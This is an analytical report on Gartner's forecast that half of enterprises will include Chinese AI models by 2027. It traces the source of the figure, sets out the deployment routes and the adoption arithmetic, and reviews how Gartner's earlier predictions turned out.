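# Gartner's forecast that half of enterprises will include Chinese AI models by 2027

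## What Gartner forecast and where the figure comes from

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecasts that by 2027 half of the world's enterprises will include Chinese large language and multimodal models in their AI portfolios, up from 5% in 2025. The figure became public in September 2026. An enterprise is a company or other large organisation that buys or builds software, and its AI portfolio is all the AI it uses, tests or builds on. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and responds to prompts with text or computer code. A multimodal model also handles images, sound or video. A model is Chinese if a developer based in China trained it, wherever it runs. The published wording covers only whether an enterprise has such a model, not how heavily it uses it.

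Most of the models in question come from four Chinese developers. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, drew attention abroad with its R1 model. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes R1 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a fraction of the computing resources. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models, which the consultancy Access Partnership ranks first inside China, with 32.1% of model calls against 18.4% for DeepSeek. Moonshot, a start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai makes the GLM series. In *AI Solution Report*, a Gartner profile of Z.ai, Sun and Mullen (2025) credit the company with a strong academic foundation and competitive prices but doubt that it has found a sustainable way to make money.

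All four release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer lets others download, modify and deploy the weights. The developer may keep the training data private. Without the weights, a customer can use a model only on the developer's terms, and the developer can change those terms or withdraw the model.

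### Gartner and its predictions

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, calls itself "a business and technology insights company". It sells research subscriptions, conversations with its analysts, help in choosing suppliers, and conferences. It publishes press releases and short abstracts, but only clients can read the notes behind them. Its clients include both buyers and sellers of technology. For example, the analyst who presented its annual predictions in October 2025 belongs to a practice for "High Tech Leaders and Providers".

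Gartner often publishes predictions of the form "by year X, Y% of enterprises will do Z". In October 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Majority of Enterprises will Deploy AI Apps or APIs in Production Environments* (2023), it expected the share of enterprises with generative AI in production to rise from 5% that year to 80% by 2026. In July 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative models that enterprises use would be specific to an industry or business process, up from 1% in 2024. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that 35% of countries would be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%. On 17 September 2026, four days before the Chinese figure appeared in the press, the firm published another forecast with the same two percentages. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $239B AI forecast*, it predicted that agentic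 workflows, in which AI systems carry out tasks of several steps, would bring in 50% of generative model revenue by 2030, up from 5% in 2025.

Such round figures look more like an analyst's judgement of scale than the next point in a measured series, though roundness alone doesn't prove this. Gartner offers the predictions as an aid to planning. When Gartner (2025) released its list for 2026 and beyond, the accompanying comment told chief information officers which changes to prioritise in order to prepare. The legal notice under its research abstracts describes the contents as opinions "which should not be construed as statements of fact" and disclaims any warranty of accuracy. It also states that the firm's analysts work without influence from third parties.

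### Tracing the figure

The forecast followed months of related advice from Gartner. On 2 June 2026, in *CIO要务:利用中国的AI模型获取竞争优势* (roughly, "CIO priority: use China's AI models for competitive advantage"), Chen and Sun (2026) told chief information officers around the world to treat Chinese suppliers as a reliable and cost-effective alternative. They also advised keeping a variety of models to protect against dependence on one supplier and supply interruptions.

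Gartner next published *2026年中国人工智能主要趋势* (2026), a new edition of its July 2025 note on China's main AI trends. The abstract, dated 18 August 2026, addresses AI leaders worldwide and names three models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, as examples of Chinese progress that is reshaping the field. It does not contain the 50% figure, and neither does the abstract of Gartner's *Track the Surge of Open-Weight AI Models and Other Key Developments* (2026), from 4 September, despite its related subject.

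Gartner announced its ten trends to the Chinese press on 15 September. *Gartner发布2026年中国AI十大趋势* (2026), a news item published that day by the portal Ifeng (凤凰网), lists all ten but does not mention the forecast. *Gartner 发布 2026 中国人工智能十大趋势*, a much longer version of the announcement from e-works dated 16 September, defines each trend in a paragraph and does not mention the forecast either.

China Daily (2026) reported the figure on 21 September under the headline *Half of global enterprises to adopt Chinese AI models by 2027*. The reporter, Li Jiaying, attributes it to "the latest Gartner report" and describes it as part of the presentation of the ten trends. The figure therefore most likely comes from the full August note, which only clients can read, or from the material that Gartner's analysts showed at the September launch. Some accounts date the forecast to October 2026, but China Daily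 had already reported it in September. Gartner (2026) published a different AI forecast on 14 October, warning that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment, meaning a loss of value on the owners' books, by the end of 2030.

The only public evidence for the figure is one article in a Chinese state newspaper, which clearly favors good news about Chinese technology. The article is weaker evidence than a Gartner press release would be, but it is still fairly reliable on the main point because it quotes a named Gartner analyst at length, includes her reservations, and is consistent with what Gartner had told its clients in June. The greater risk is that a short news summary left out a condition or definition from the original forecast.

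### The reasons that Gartner's analyst gives

The analyst is Fay Fei, or Fei Tianqi in the Chinese reports, a director analyst at Gartner. Her ten trends fall into four layers, each building on the one before. The first is technological self-reliance, which covers domestic chips for domestic models and what Gartner calls the resilience of the model stack, meaning a company's ability to keep its AI running if a supplier fails or a government cuts off access. The second is pragmatic model innovation, which includes the open-weight strategy, multimodal content creation and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The third covers AI agents for companies and individuals, along with the business knowledge that agents need. The fourth covers new products and organisations built around AI, including robots and other physical systems. The 50% forecast is thus a by-product of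 research about China's AI industry, and Gartner did not present it as the result of a study of enterprises elsewhere.

Fei's first reason is cost. She told China Daily that China's emphasis on cost efficiency and engineering optimisation is turning its models into a foundation for developers worldwide, and that this is "lowering deployment barriers". Her other main reason is openness. A business that has the weights can adapt the model to its own purposes and decide where to run it, which gives it more control over its costs and data, and joint work around the models speeds up experiments. She also cites China's large home market, its talent and infrastructure, and the quick deployment of models in many kinds of business, which gives developers experience to learn from.

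Earlier Gartner research partly supports Fei's cost argument and partly complicates it. In August 2024, Fang, Yin and colleagues reported in *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, a Gartner note on the price war among Chinese developers, that several developers had cut the cost of using their models by more than 90%. But they expected very little short-term effect on enterprises, in part because companies had few choices about how to deploy the models. If Fei is right, open weights have since removed that obstacle.

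How long the developers keep giving the weights away depends partly on why they do it. Researchers at Stanford University, whose analysis The Decoder summarised in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, point to American export controls, which have kept the most powerful chips from Chinese developers since October 2022. The developers responded with designs that need less computing power, and their licences have become more generous over time. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Egypt Independent that openness also offers protection against American sanctions, because others could still use products based on a sanctioned developer's open models. In the same article, Jenny Xiao of the investment firm Leonis Capital attributed the openness to Chinese consumers and companies not paying for software. On her account, openness is a response to a weak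 home market, and a developer that found paying customers might have less reason to continue it.

Enterprises can add a Chinese model while keeping the American models they already have. Gartner's advice on costs, as CIO Dive reported it, includes sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it and using low-cost or open-source models for part of the work. A company that follows this advice ends up with several models, so adding a Chinese one is a much smaller step than switching suppliers. Budget pressure also encourages companies to add cheaper models. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide spending on AI models and platforms to reach $64 billion in 2026, up from $39 billion in 2025, and describes closer scrutiny of what enterprises get for the money. In June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026), the firm's analysts were also telling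 clients that the leading models' abilities were converging and that data quality and business processes deserved more attention than the newest model. Price would matter more in choosing between models that are nearly interchangeable.

Fei said the industry is still moving from proof of concept to deployment at scale, and that a strong model does not necessarily give reliable business results. New abilities arrive suddenly with each version, she said, but commercial value "must grow incrementally through deployment". In a Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach, which supports her general point. Her caution is consistent with the forecast, because a company can include a Chinese model in its portfolio long before it gets reliable results from it. Reaching 50% would therefore be weak evidence of how much of the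 world's business runs on these models.

### Four ways to come to use a Chinese model

The most direct way is the developer's own API, a connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model that the developer runs. The developer charges by the token, which is roughly a word or part of one. This takes the least effort, but every request goes to the developer's servers, along with any customer data or source code it contains.

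A company can avoid that by using an open-weight model. A Western cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft can download the weights and offer the model from its own data centres. The customer then deals with a supplier it already knows, and the Chinese developer never sees the requests. The company can also host the model itself, on its own machines or on rented servers. Access Partnership reports that 60% of enterprises in China run language models in local data centres or similar private arrangements. Self-hosting gives a company the most control over its data, but the company must then secure and maintain the model, which one expert quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* says "adds an extra layer of security challenges". Self-hosting also does not remove biases or weaknesses that the model acquired in training.

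A company can also use a Chinese model without having chosen one. Software makers take an open-weight model, train it further, and sell products built on the resulting derivative model, which often has a new name. Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece, gives the example of Cursor, a widely used American programming tool whose maker built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A firm whose programmers use such a tool may have a Chinese model in its portfolio without knowing it.

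Another expert in the ITPro article argues that a model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and that a buyer should ask where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the machines and how updates arrive. These questions can have four different sets of answers for the same model, depending on how it is deployed.

### What Gartner has not made public

Gartner does not state in its public texts which of these four routes count towards the 50%. It also does not specify how large an organisation must be to qualify as an enterprise, whether the worldwide total includes companies in China, whether a trial is enough for a model to be "included", or whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

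The 5% figure for 2025 is also unexplained. It could come from a survey, conversations with clients or an analyst's estimate. China Daily reports that 16% of "respondents" had built AI agents into their products or services, so part of the research used at least one survey, but it does not identify the respondents or connect them with the forecast. Gartner's general description of its methods lists proprietary studies, the practices of peers, trend analysis and quantitative modelling, any of which could have produced either number.

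## What the numbers imply

Gartner published two percentages and two years. Working out what they require means assuming values for anything Gartner didn't specify. Depending on those assumptions, the forecast ranges from nearly impossible to almost certain to come true.

### What counts as including a model

On the loosest reading, an enterprise includes a Chinese model if even one employee uses one. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) covers 79 organisations that the company monitored in the first half of 2026. All of them had at least one employee sending data to an AI tool based in China, although half had four or fewer. Harmonic sells software that detects this kind of use, and its customers are not a random sample of the world's enterprises. Still, the share of enterprises that meet this loose definition is probably already far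 above 50%.

Gartner is very unlikely to have counted that way in 2025. Harmonic Security's *Code Red?* (2025) analysed about 14,000 users in the United States and Britain over 30 days and found that 7.95% of employees in the average enterprise used a Chinese tool. Even if those employees had all worked at companies where everybody used one, about 8% of the companies would have had a user, which is more than Gartner's 5%. In practice the users must have worked at many more companies.

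At the other extreme, "include" could mean that an enterprise regularly uses a Chinese model across the whole business. Gartner's survey found that 22% of organisations used AI of any origin this way. That share would have to more than double by 2027, even if every one of those organisations used a Chinese model, so Gartner's analysts are very unlikely to have meant this.

The forecast could plausibly count an enterprise once it has a pilot, or only once it has a system in production, and the gap between the two is large. S&P Global (2025) found that the proportion of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17% to 42%. If pilots count, it also matters whether they still count after the company has ended them, because if they do, the total can't fall when companies stop using Chinese models.

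An enterprise might also count if it uses a supplier's product that contains a Chinese model. This could matter a great deal, since Gartner expected companies to get AI mostly from their existing software provider throughout 2026. A provider with 1,000 enterprise customers could add up to 1,000 enterprises to the total by changing the model behind one product. But a survey would miss customers unaware of the change, so Gartner would have to estimate their number from what it knows about suppliers.

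Gartner probably counts any enterprise that knowingly uses, tests or builds on a Chinese model, even in a pilot. That reading fits the word "portfolio" and a low figure for 2025. A large company can easily meet this threshold, because it takes only one team.

Suppose a company has 14 teams that choose their tools independently, and each has a 5% chance of using a Chinese model. These are all assumptions. The chance that no team uses one is 0.95 to the 14th power, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one does, and that the company therefore counts, is about 51%. With three teams it would be 14%, and with 100 teams over 99%. The result depends heavily on whether Gartner's enterprises are mostly very large companies or include many medium-sized ones.

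The same calculation, run in reverse, gives each team's chance of having a Chinese model. If every enterprise had 14 independent teams, that chance would be about 0.4% under Gartner's 5% figure for 2025 and about 4.8% under its 50% forecast for 2027. The forecast could therefore come true even if more than 95% of teams had no Chinese model.

Teams in a real company don't choose independently. They share a security department, a purchasing office and often a single AI platform, so one decision can ban Chinese models for every team or make one available to all of them. Suppose that half of companies ban Chinese models and that in the other half each team has a 10% chance of using one. The average chance per team is still 5%, but only 39% of companies now include a Chinese model. If all the teams in a company always make the same choice, the figure falls to 5%. Whether the forecast comes true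 therefore depends largely on company policy, and the decisions of a few thousand security and purchasing departments could matter more than programmers' preferences.

### How fast the share would have to rise

Gartner expects the share of enterprises with a Chinese AI model to rise tenfold in two years, from 5% to 50%. Odds are more useful than percentages for measuring the speed of adoption here, because a share's growth has to slow as it gets close to 100%. The odds are the ratio of enterprises that have a Chinese model to those that don't. Under Gartner's forecast, they would rise 19-fold, from 1:19 to 1:1.

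The standard model of how a new technology spreads is the S-shaped logistic curve. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point and slows as fewer holdouts remain. If *p* is the share of adopters, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and on a logistic curve they grow by the same factor every year. Going from 5% to 50% raises the odds 19-fold, from 1/19 to 1. Over two years, that requires a factor of √19, or about 4.4, each year. If the 5% applies to the end of 2025 and the 50% to the end of 2027, the odds at the end of 2026 would be about 4.4/19, which is a share of about 19%.

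The dates are also assumptions, and changing them alters the curve considerably. "In 2025" could refer to the middle of the year, when an analyst might have run a survey, and "by 2027" could mean before that year begins.

| Assumed dates for 5% and 50% | Yearly growth in odds | Share when the forecast appeared (21 September 2026) | Share at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, end of 2027 | 4.4-fold | 13% | 19% |
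| Middle of 2025, end of 2027 | 3.2-fold | 18% | 24% |
| End of 2025, start of 2027 | 19-fold | 31% | 50% |

The end of 2027 is the more natural and more generous reading of "by 2027". If the phrase meant the start of the year, almost a third of enterprises would already have had a Chinese model when the figure appeared in the press, and the share would have had to reach half in little more than three months. If Gartner had believed this, it would probably have described the shift as already happening.

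Most of the rise would come during 2027. Going from 19% to 50% that year means that nearly four in ten of the enterprises without a Chinese model in January would add one by the end of December. That share would have to be higher if other enterprises dropped theirs.

Gartner has forecast growth this fast before. In October 2023, it predicted that the share of enterprises with generative AI in production would rise from 5% to 80% in three years. That implies the odds would grow 4.2-fold a year, almost exactly the same pace as in the new forecast. But the earlier prediction covered generative AI from any supplier, while the new one covers only Chinese models, which some enterprises won't use or aren't allowed to use.

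Such refusals mean that the remaining enterprises must adopt faster. Under the simple logistic curve, every enterprise eventually adopts, and the share would reach 81% by the end of 2028. If 40% of enterprises never included a Chinese model, the ceiling would be 60%. The 5% and 50% would then be 8% and 83% of the enterprises open to including one, and the odds within this group would have to rise 55-fold instead of 19-fold. The share of all enterprises would need to be about 24% at the end of 2026.

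The logistic curve is only a convenient assumption. Straight-line growth from 5% to 50% would reach 27.5% at the end of 2026, and growth by a constant percentage would reach 16%. For the later dates, a share well below 15% in a careful survey around the turn of the year, using Gartner's definition, would be a bad sign for the forecast.

### Companies in China

"Enterprises worldwide" ought to include companies in China, where Chinese models are the ordinary choice. It is difficult to reconcile this with the 5%.

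The worldwide share is an average of the share in China and the share elsewhere, weighted by the number of enterprises in each. Suppose that 15% of enterprises are in China. The worldwide share of 5% in 2025 would then mean that at most a third of enterprises in China (5/15) used Chinese models that year, even if none elsewhere did. If 90% of enterprises in China use them in 2027, they would contribute 13.5 points of the forecast 50%, and about 43% of enterprises outside China would have to use a Chinese model to make up the other 36.5 points.

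| Assumed share of enterprises in China | Highest possible use in China in 2025 | Use needed outside China in 2027, if 90% in China |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 46% |
| 15% | 33% | 43% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% |

Gartner has not published the real weight, but spending gives a rough guide. According to Software Strategies Blog, which had access to the country data, Gartner's China region accounted for $4.1 billion of the $39 billion the world spent on AI models and platforms in 2025, or about 10%. But the region includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, and its share of spending may differ from its share of companies.

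The published figures on AI use in China are mostly above the 33% ceiling. The highest come from a survey of 1,600 decision-makers by the American software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research. Of the Chinese respondents, 83% used generative AI, compared with 65% of the Americans (South China Morning Post, *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country’s progress*). The global average was 54% (Gordon, 2024, *Over 80% of China’s businesses already use generative AI*). The survey dates from 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made generative AI models much more popular in China.

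The consultancy Accenture used a stricter measure in its survey of more than 160 Chinese companies in seven sectors. *All-in on AI increasingly a biz decision* (Fan, 2025) reports that 46% were using generative AI at scale, but only 9% were seeing significant gains in productivity, revenue and profitability. The market researcher IDC found that more than 60% of leading Chinese enterprises had begun using generative AI in core business processes such as research, customer service and marketing.

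None of these surveys included a question specifically about Chinese models. But in the first half of 2025 three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and TikTok's owner ByteDance, together handled about 42% of enterprise model calls in China, so many of the companies there that use generative AI probably use a Chinese model somewhere. There is also some direct evidence from the roughly 100 companies that the central government owns. Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025) cites an incomplete count of more than 20 that had integrated DeepSeek by 24 February 2025, about a month after R1 came out. Data Thinking Notes' *How China’s State‑Owned Giants Are Accelerating AI with DeepSeek* puts the share at 45%, citing the research firm iFenxi. This second-hand figure from a blog deserves little weight, but it is compatible with the newspaper's partial count.

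If Accenture's 46% held for all companies in China, and that 46% all used Chinese models, a 15% weight for China would give 6.9% of the world's enterprises before counting any elsewhere. IDC's 60% would give 9%. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong.

These surveys may overstate ordinary use. Accenture's sample is small, IDC's figure is only for leading enterprises, and large companies usually adopt new software first. If the typical Chinese enterprise was far behind those surveyed, the 5% could still include China, but almost no enterprises elsewhere would have been using these models. Gartner might also have counted something narrower than use, but this is hard to believe. Its measure would have to be stricter than Accenture's "at scale", and "include in their AI portfolios" sounds much looser.

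The simplest explanation is that the 5% describes enterprises outside China, or a group of clients or survey respondents that includes few Chinese companies. The China Daily article fits this, since it presents the forecast as a sign of "growing international demand". If so, half or nearly half of enterprises outside China would have to include Chinese models by 2027 for the forecast to come true.

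The forecast is more believable if it leaves China out. Counting China at a 15% weight lowers the target for the rest of the world by about seven points, to 43%, but it also lowers the starting point there. Suppose that 30% of companies in China used Chinese models in 2025. They would account for 4.5 of the 5 points of adoption that year, leaving adoption elsewhere at 0.6%. To get from 0.6% to 43% in two years, the odds of adoption outside China would have to rise about 127-fold, compared with 19-fold if China is left out. On a logistic curve, the share outside China would be only about 6% at the end of 2026, so nearly all of the growth would have to happen in the final year.

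### Enterprises, tokens and spending

The share of enterprises that include Chinese models can be very different from those models' share of tokens or spending. Suppose all enterprises use the same number of tokens, and half of them send a tenth of their tokens to a Chinese model at a tenth of the usual price. Chinese models would then process 5% of all tokens and account for about 0.5% of spending.

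The token share can also be larger than the enterprise share. Suppose only ten of the 100 enterprises use Chinese models, but these ten are software companies that each use 20 times as many tokens as each of the others and send all of them to Chinese models. The token share is then 69%, and the enterprise share is 10%. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as other models, the spending share is 18%. All the values in both examples are assumed, but gaps of this size occur in practice. On a gateway run by the cloud company Vercel, open-weight models from all countries processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 and accounted for 14% of estimated spending, according to Software Strategies Blog.

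Falling costs can widen the gap between token use and spending. Gartner (2026) expects that by 2030, running a trillion-parameter language model will cost AI providers over 90% less than in 2025. If providers pass the savings on, customers could use ten times as many tokens for the same money.

Gartner's public spending forecasts give the size of the AI model market but do not separate Chinese models from others. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) expected the world to spend $43.4 billion on AI models in 2027. By May, that forecast had risen to $59.2 billion, according to the table in Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026*, and Gartner (2026) put all AI spending for 2026 at $2.59 trillion. In November, Gartner put its forecast for 2027 model spending at $51 billion.

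| Date of Gartner's forecast | Model spending in 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $14.4 billion | $26.4 billion | $43.4 billion |
| May 2026 | $15.5 billion | $32.6 billion | $59.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $13.0 billion | $28.3 billion | not in the release |
| November 2026 | not in the release | $28 billion | $51 billion |

Between May and July, Gartner lowered its model forecast by a cumulative $57.8 billion but raised the growth rate for 2026 from 110% to 117%. Software Strategies Blog attributes this combination to cost pressure. The growth rate rose partly because Gartner cut its 2025 figure by 16% and its 2026 figure by only 13%, so growth is now measured from a smaller base. Cheaper models may well have contributed to the lower forecast, but the higher growth rate is not evidence that they did.

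Gartner expects spending on models to grow about fourfold from 2025 to 2027, while the share of enterprises with a Chinese model grows tenfold. If those enterprises account for half of the $51 billion in spending forecast for 2027 and spend a tenth of their model budgets on Chinese models, those models would receive about $2.6 billion, or 5% of the market. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and Gartner has published nothing that confirms it.

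Much of what companies spend to use Chinese models would not appear in the model market. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself may pay the developer nothing, but it has to pay for servers, software and staff. Arunasree Cheparthi, a Gartner analyst, told Channel Dive that models such as Kimi K2.5 lower the cost of entry and will raise spending on platforms and integration services. In a version of the November table in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on the forecast, total AI spending in 2027 is $4.05 trillion, so models account for little more than 1%.

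In a September 2026 forecast analysis for clients, Gartner also estimated that companies selling access to their models will lose $25 billion in revenue by 2030, Software Strategies Blog reports. Gartner expects the loss to come from customers switching to open-weight models and running models themselves. In the same analysis, it predicts that open models, or models that enterprises control themselves, will handle 30% of companies' routine, high-volume work by 2030, compared with 5% in 2025.

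The closest public source from Gartner itself is the abstract of *Exploit the Open GenAI Model Cost Arbitrage to Expand Product Margins* (2026), published on 6 July. It describes a "$25B cost arbitrage" available to software companies and system integrators that move work to open-weight models. The sum is the same, but the abstract presents it as a saving for the companies that switch, not a loss for the model sellers. Both figures may well come from one calculation, since a customer's saving is a seller's lost revenue. But the abstract gives neither a year nor a method, so the link is a guess.

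In either form, the $25 billion is little evidence for or against the 50% forecast, because it is for 2030, not 2027, and covers open-weight models from every country. It is also small compared with the $139 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on generative models in 2030. If it is an annual figure, open models and self-hosting would reduce the sellers' revenue that year by about 15%.

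In the same client research, Gartner forecasts that two vendors will take 85% of foundation-model revenue in each of North America and the Asia-Pacific region by 2030. A Chinese developer could be one of the two in Asia. In North America, both vendors will more likely be American. In that case, Gartner's forecasts are compatible only if many enterprises there include Chinese models but pay the models' developers very little.

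## How Gartner's earlier forecasts turned out

Gartner has made many predictions about AI adoption in the same form as its forecast about Chinese models, and five of them have deadlines that have passed or are close. The outcomes in the table are estimates, mostly from surveys whose definitions differ from Gartner's.

| Prediction | Starting figure | Deadline | Likely outcome | Can anyone measure it? |
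|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI | Under 5% in 2023 | "By 2026" | True | Yes, with a survey |
| Companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial | None | End of 2025 | Probably true | Roughly |
| Half of organisations will require "AI-free" skills tests | None | "Through 2026" | Probably false | Yes, with a survey |
| Half of China's AI industry will adopt open-source generative models | None reported | "By 2026" | Probably true | Not without a definition of the industry |
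| More than half of enterprises' generative models will be domain-specific | 1% in 2024 | 2027, or 2028 in a later account | Open, but behind schedule | Only by counting models |

### Generative AI in 80% of enterprises

Gartner's October 2023 prediction is the closest match to its forecast about Chinese models. Gartner (2023) expected that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises "will have used" generative AI APIs or models, "and/or deployed" applications with generative AI in production environments, up from less than 5% in 2023. It is unclear whether "in production environments" also applies to the use of APIs and models or only to the applications. Campus Technology applied it to both, which makes the forecast harder to meet. The phrase isn't in Gartner's headline, so it probably applies only to the applications. On that reading, a company that tried a model once through an API and then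 stopped would still count.

On this reading, the prediction has almost certainly come true. In the 2024 SAS survey, 54% of organisations worldwide already used generative AI, and much of the adoption since then has come through software suppliers. Gartner (2024) predicted that more than 80% of independent software vendors would embed generative AI in their products by 2026, so an enterprise could meet the definition by installing an update. The stricter reading is probably satisfied too, because it requires only one application in production.

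The starting figure of "less than 5%" is more doubtful. In a Gartner poll from March and April 2023, 4% of respondents had generative AI in production and 15% were piloting it. In a later poll of more than 1,400 executives, which Gartner (2023) published eight days before the prediction, the figures were 10% and 45%. In the last quarter of 2023, Gartner (2024) surveyed 644 people at organisations in the United States, Germany and Britain, and 29% reported having deployed generative AI and using it. The worldwide share may well have been lower, since these countries are rich and adopt software early. The starting figure fits the spring poll but was probably out of date by October. It also covers only production use, while the target seems to include any use.

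This makes the 2023 prediction a weaker precedent than it first appears. It matches the pace of the forecast for Chinese models only if adoption started at 5%. Starting from 29%, the odds grow 2.1-fold a year, not 4.2-fold. Gartner seems to have been right about the level adoption would reach, but it overstated the growth needed to get there.

The 5% figure for Chinese models in 2025 could be too low for the same reasons. If the true share was 15%, the odds would have to rise less than sixfold to reach 50%, instead of 19-fold. If the starting figure was outdated, the forecast would be less impressive and more likely to come true.

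### Abandoned projects and "AI-free" tests

In July 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works. It expected the causes to be poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. The prediction had an exact deadline but gave only a minimum rate, so an abandonment rate of 90% would also have made it true.

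Gartner already had reason to think 30% was a safe forecast. In its late 2023 survey, respondents reported that on average only 48% of their AI projects of all kinds reached production. The other 52% can include projects that were still under way or never reached a trial, so it is not an abandonment rate. Even so, generative projects would have had to do much better than ordinary AI projects to keep their abandonment rate below 30%.

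Gartner's forecast that at least 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept was probably right. S&P Global found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. If every company had the same number of initiatives, those companies alone would account for the loss of at least 21% of the total, and the rest would have to abandon only about 16% of theirs for the total to reach 30%. S&P's figures cover all AI and abandonment at any point before production, so they are close to what Gartner predicted but don't measure exactly the same thing.

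In October 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that, through 2026, the loss of critical-thinking skills from using generative AI would push half of the world's organisations to require "AI-free" skills assessments. This prediction has probably failed, because it is very unlikely that half of all organisations added a formal procedure to their hiring or staff reviews in little more than a year. A survey could establish how many have such a test, but it would be hard to establish why they introduced it.

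The 80% prediction was much easier to fulfil because suppliers could add generative AI to products that companies already had. Chinese models added this way would count towards the 2027 forecast only if Gartner includes enterprises that don't know they have one. Otherwise, most enterprises will have to choose to use one, and some will need their security department's approval first.

### An earlier prediction from the same series

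The 2025 edition of Gartner's China trends, which also quoted Fei, predicted that 50% of China's AI industry would adopt open-source generative models by 2026, according to *What Are China's Top 10 AI Trends for 2025?* on the blog Data Thinking Notes. The post gives no starting figure and doesn't explain what counts as the "AI industry" or as adoption.

The prediction is probably true, and may have been true when Gartner made it. Even some of China's large state-owned companies had integrated DeepSeek by then, and companies whose main business is AI were presumably ahead of them. This is mildly encouraging for the new forecast, since it suggests Gartner's China team judged the direction of the market correctly. But the team was then predicting what Chinese companies would do with models that were cheap, familiar and politically welcome, and companies elsewhere, such as a bank in Frankfurt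 or Chicago, are in a different position.

### Domain-specific models and the later deadline

In July 2025 Gartner set a 2027 deadline for its prediction about domain-specific models, which are made for one industry or business function. *Domain-Specific Language Models*, a page from an unofficial tracker of Gartner's predictions, lists the same prediction with a 2028 deadline. The tracker files the prediction under 2026, so the 2028 date more likely comes from a later Gartner text than from a copying error. If so, Gartner moved the deadline back a year within months of making the prediction.

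Spending figures suggest why it might have wanted to. In the table Gartner published with the prediction, specialised models accounted for $302 million of the $5.7 billion spent on generative models in 2024, or 5%. Gartner's July 2026 figures put their share at 12% for 2025 and 17% for 2026. The share is rising quickly, but growth at either year's rate would still leave it well short of half in 2027.

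This doesn't settle the matter, because the prediction counts models rather than spending. A company that adapts one open-weight model for ten departments might have ten domain-specific models, pay almost nothing for them, and still use a single general model for most of its work. Gartner acknowledged in the July 2025 release that domain-specific models have an impact beyond the direct spending on them. Without a rule for what counts as one model, Gartner could report success in 2027 or 2028 and nobody outside the firm could check.

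The same two releases can also be used to check Gartner's market forecasts, which are easier to score. In July 2025 Gartner expected spending on generative models to total $14.2 billion that year. A year later it put the 2025 figure at $13.0 billion, so the forecast was about 9% too high. Its forecast for general-purpose foundation models was 14% too high, while actual spending on specialised models was 38% above the forecast. Both sets of numbers are Gartner's own, and it may have changed what it counts between the two releases. An error of 9% is still respectable in a market that more than doubled in a year, though half of that year had passed when Gartner made the forecast.

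Analysts distinguish forecasts from predictions. *Prediction affliction* (Hartstein, 2016) describes a forecast as the output of a model built on hard data such as revenue or shipments, and a prediction as an idea or trend that has some probability of happening. By that standard, the 50% figure for Chinese models looks like a prediction, so Gartner's record on market size is of little help in judging it.

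Some of Gartner's predictions are too vague to score. In its October 2023 release, Gartner also predicted that organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a "50% improvement in terms of adoption, business goals and user acceptance" by 2026. These are three different outcomes, and Gartner named no comparison group. Gartner (2018) predicted that 80% of AI projects would "remain alchemy" through 2020. The forecast about Chinese AI models is much better, because a survey with a clear definition could test it.

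### How often analysts are right

Evidence on Gartner's overall accuracy is thin and consists mostly of examples that journalists or competitors picked because they were embarrassing. The best known is from 2009, when Gartner predicted that Nokia's Symbian would be the leading mobile operating system in 2012 and that Android would have 14.5% of the market. Hartstein writes that Symbian had almost disappeared by the end of 2012, and Android became the world's leading mobile operating system. Also in 2009, according to Tech Monitor, Gartner projected the sharpest decline in PC shipments in history, then reported the strongest growth in seven years. Its competitors have made similar mistakes. IDC expected Windows Phone to overtake Apple's iOS by 2016, but Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market at the end of that year.

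These examples don't show a general tendency to exaggerate. Hartstein also describes how the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla compared mobile phone forecasts from Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and Jupiter. In 2002 the firms expected average growth of 16% a year, which would have made the market about 35% larger by 2004, but it doubled. They underestimated growth again in 2006 and 2008. Analysts can therefore be too cautious about a technology that is spreading quickly, as Gartner was about Android, an open system that any phone maker could adopt. Chinese open-weight models have some of the same advantage.

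Computerworld did a somewhat broader check in the late 1990s, reviewing predictions that leading research firms had presented earlier in the decade on subjects from Java to outsourcing. It found that the firms had generally done an outstanding job on established technology such as mainframes and storage, but their record was less impressive in newer areas. Chinese models are a newer area, and their use also depends on governments, a factor that mainframe analysts rarely had to consider.

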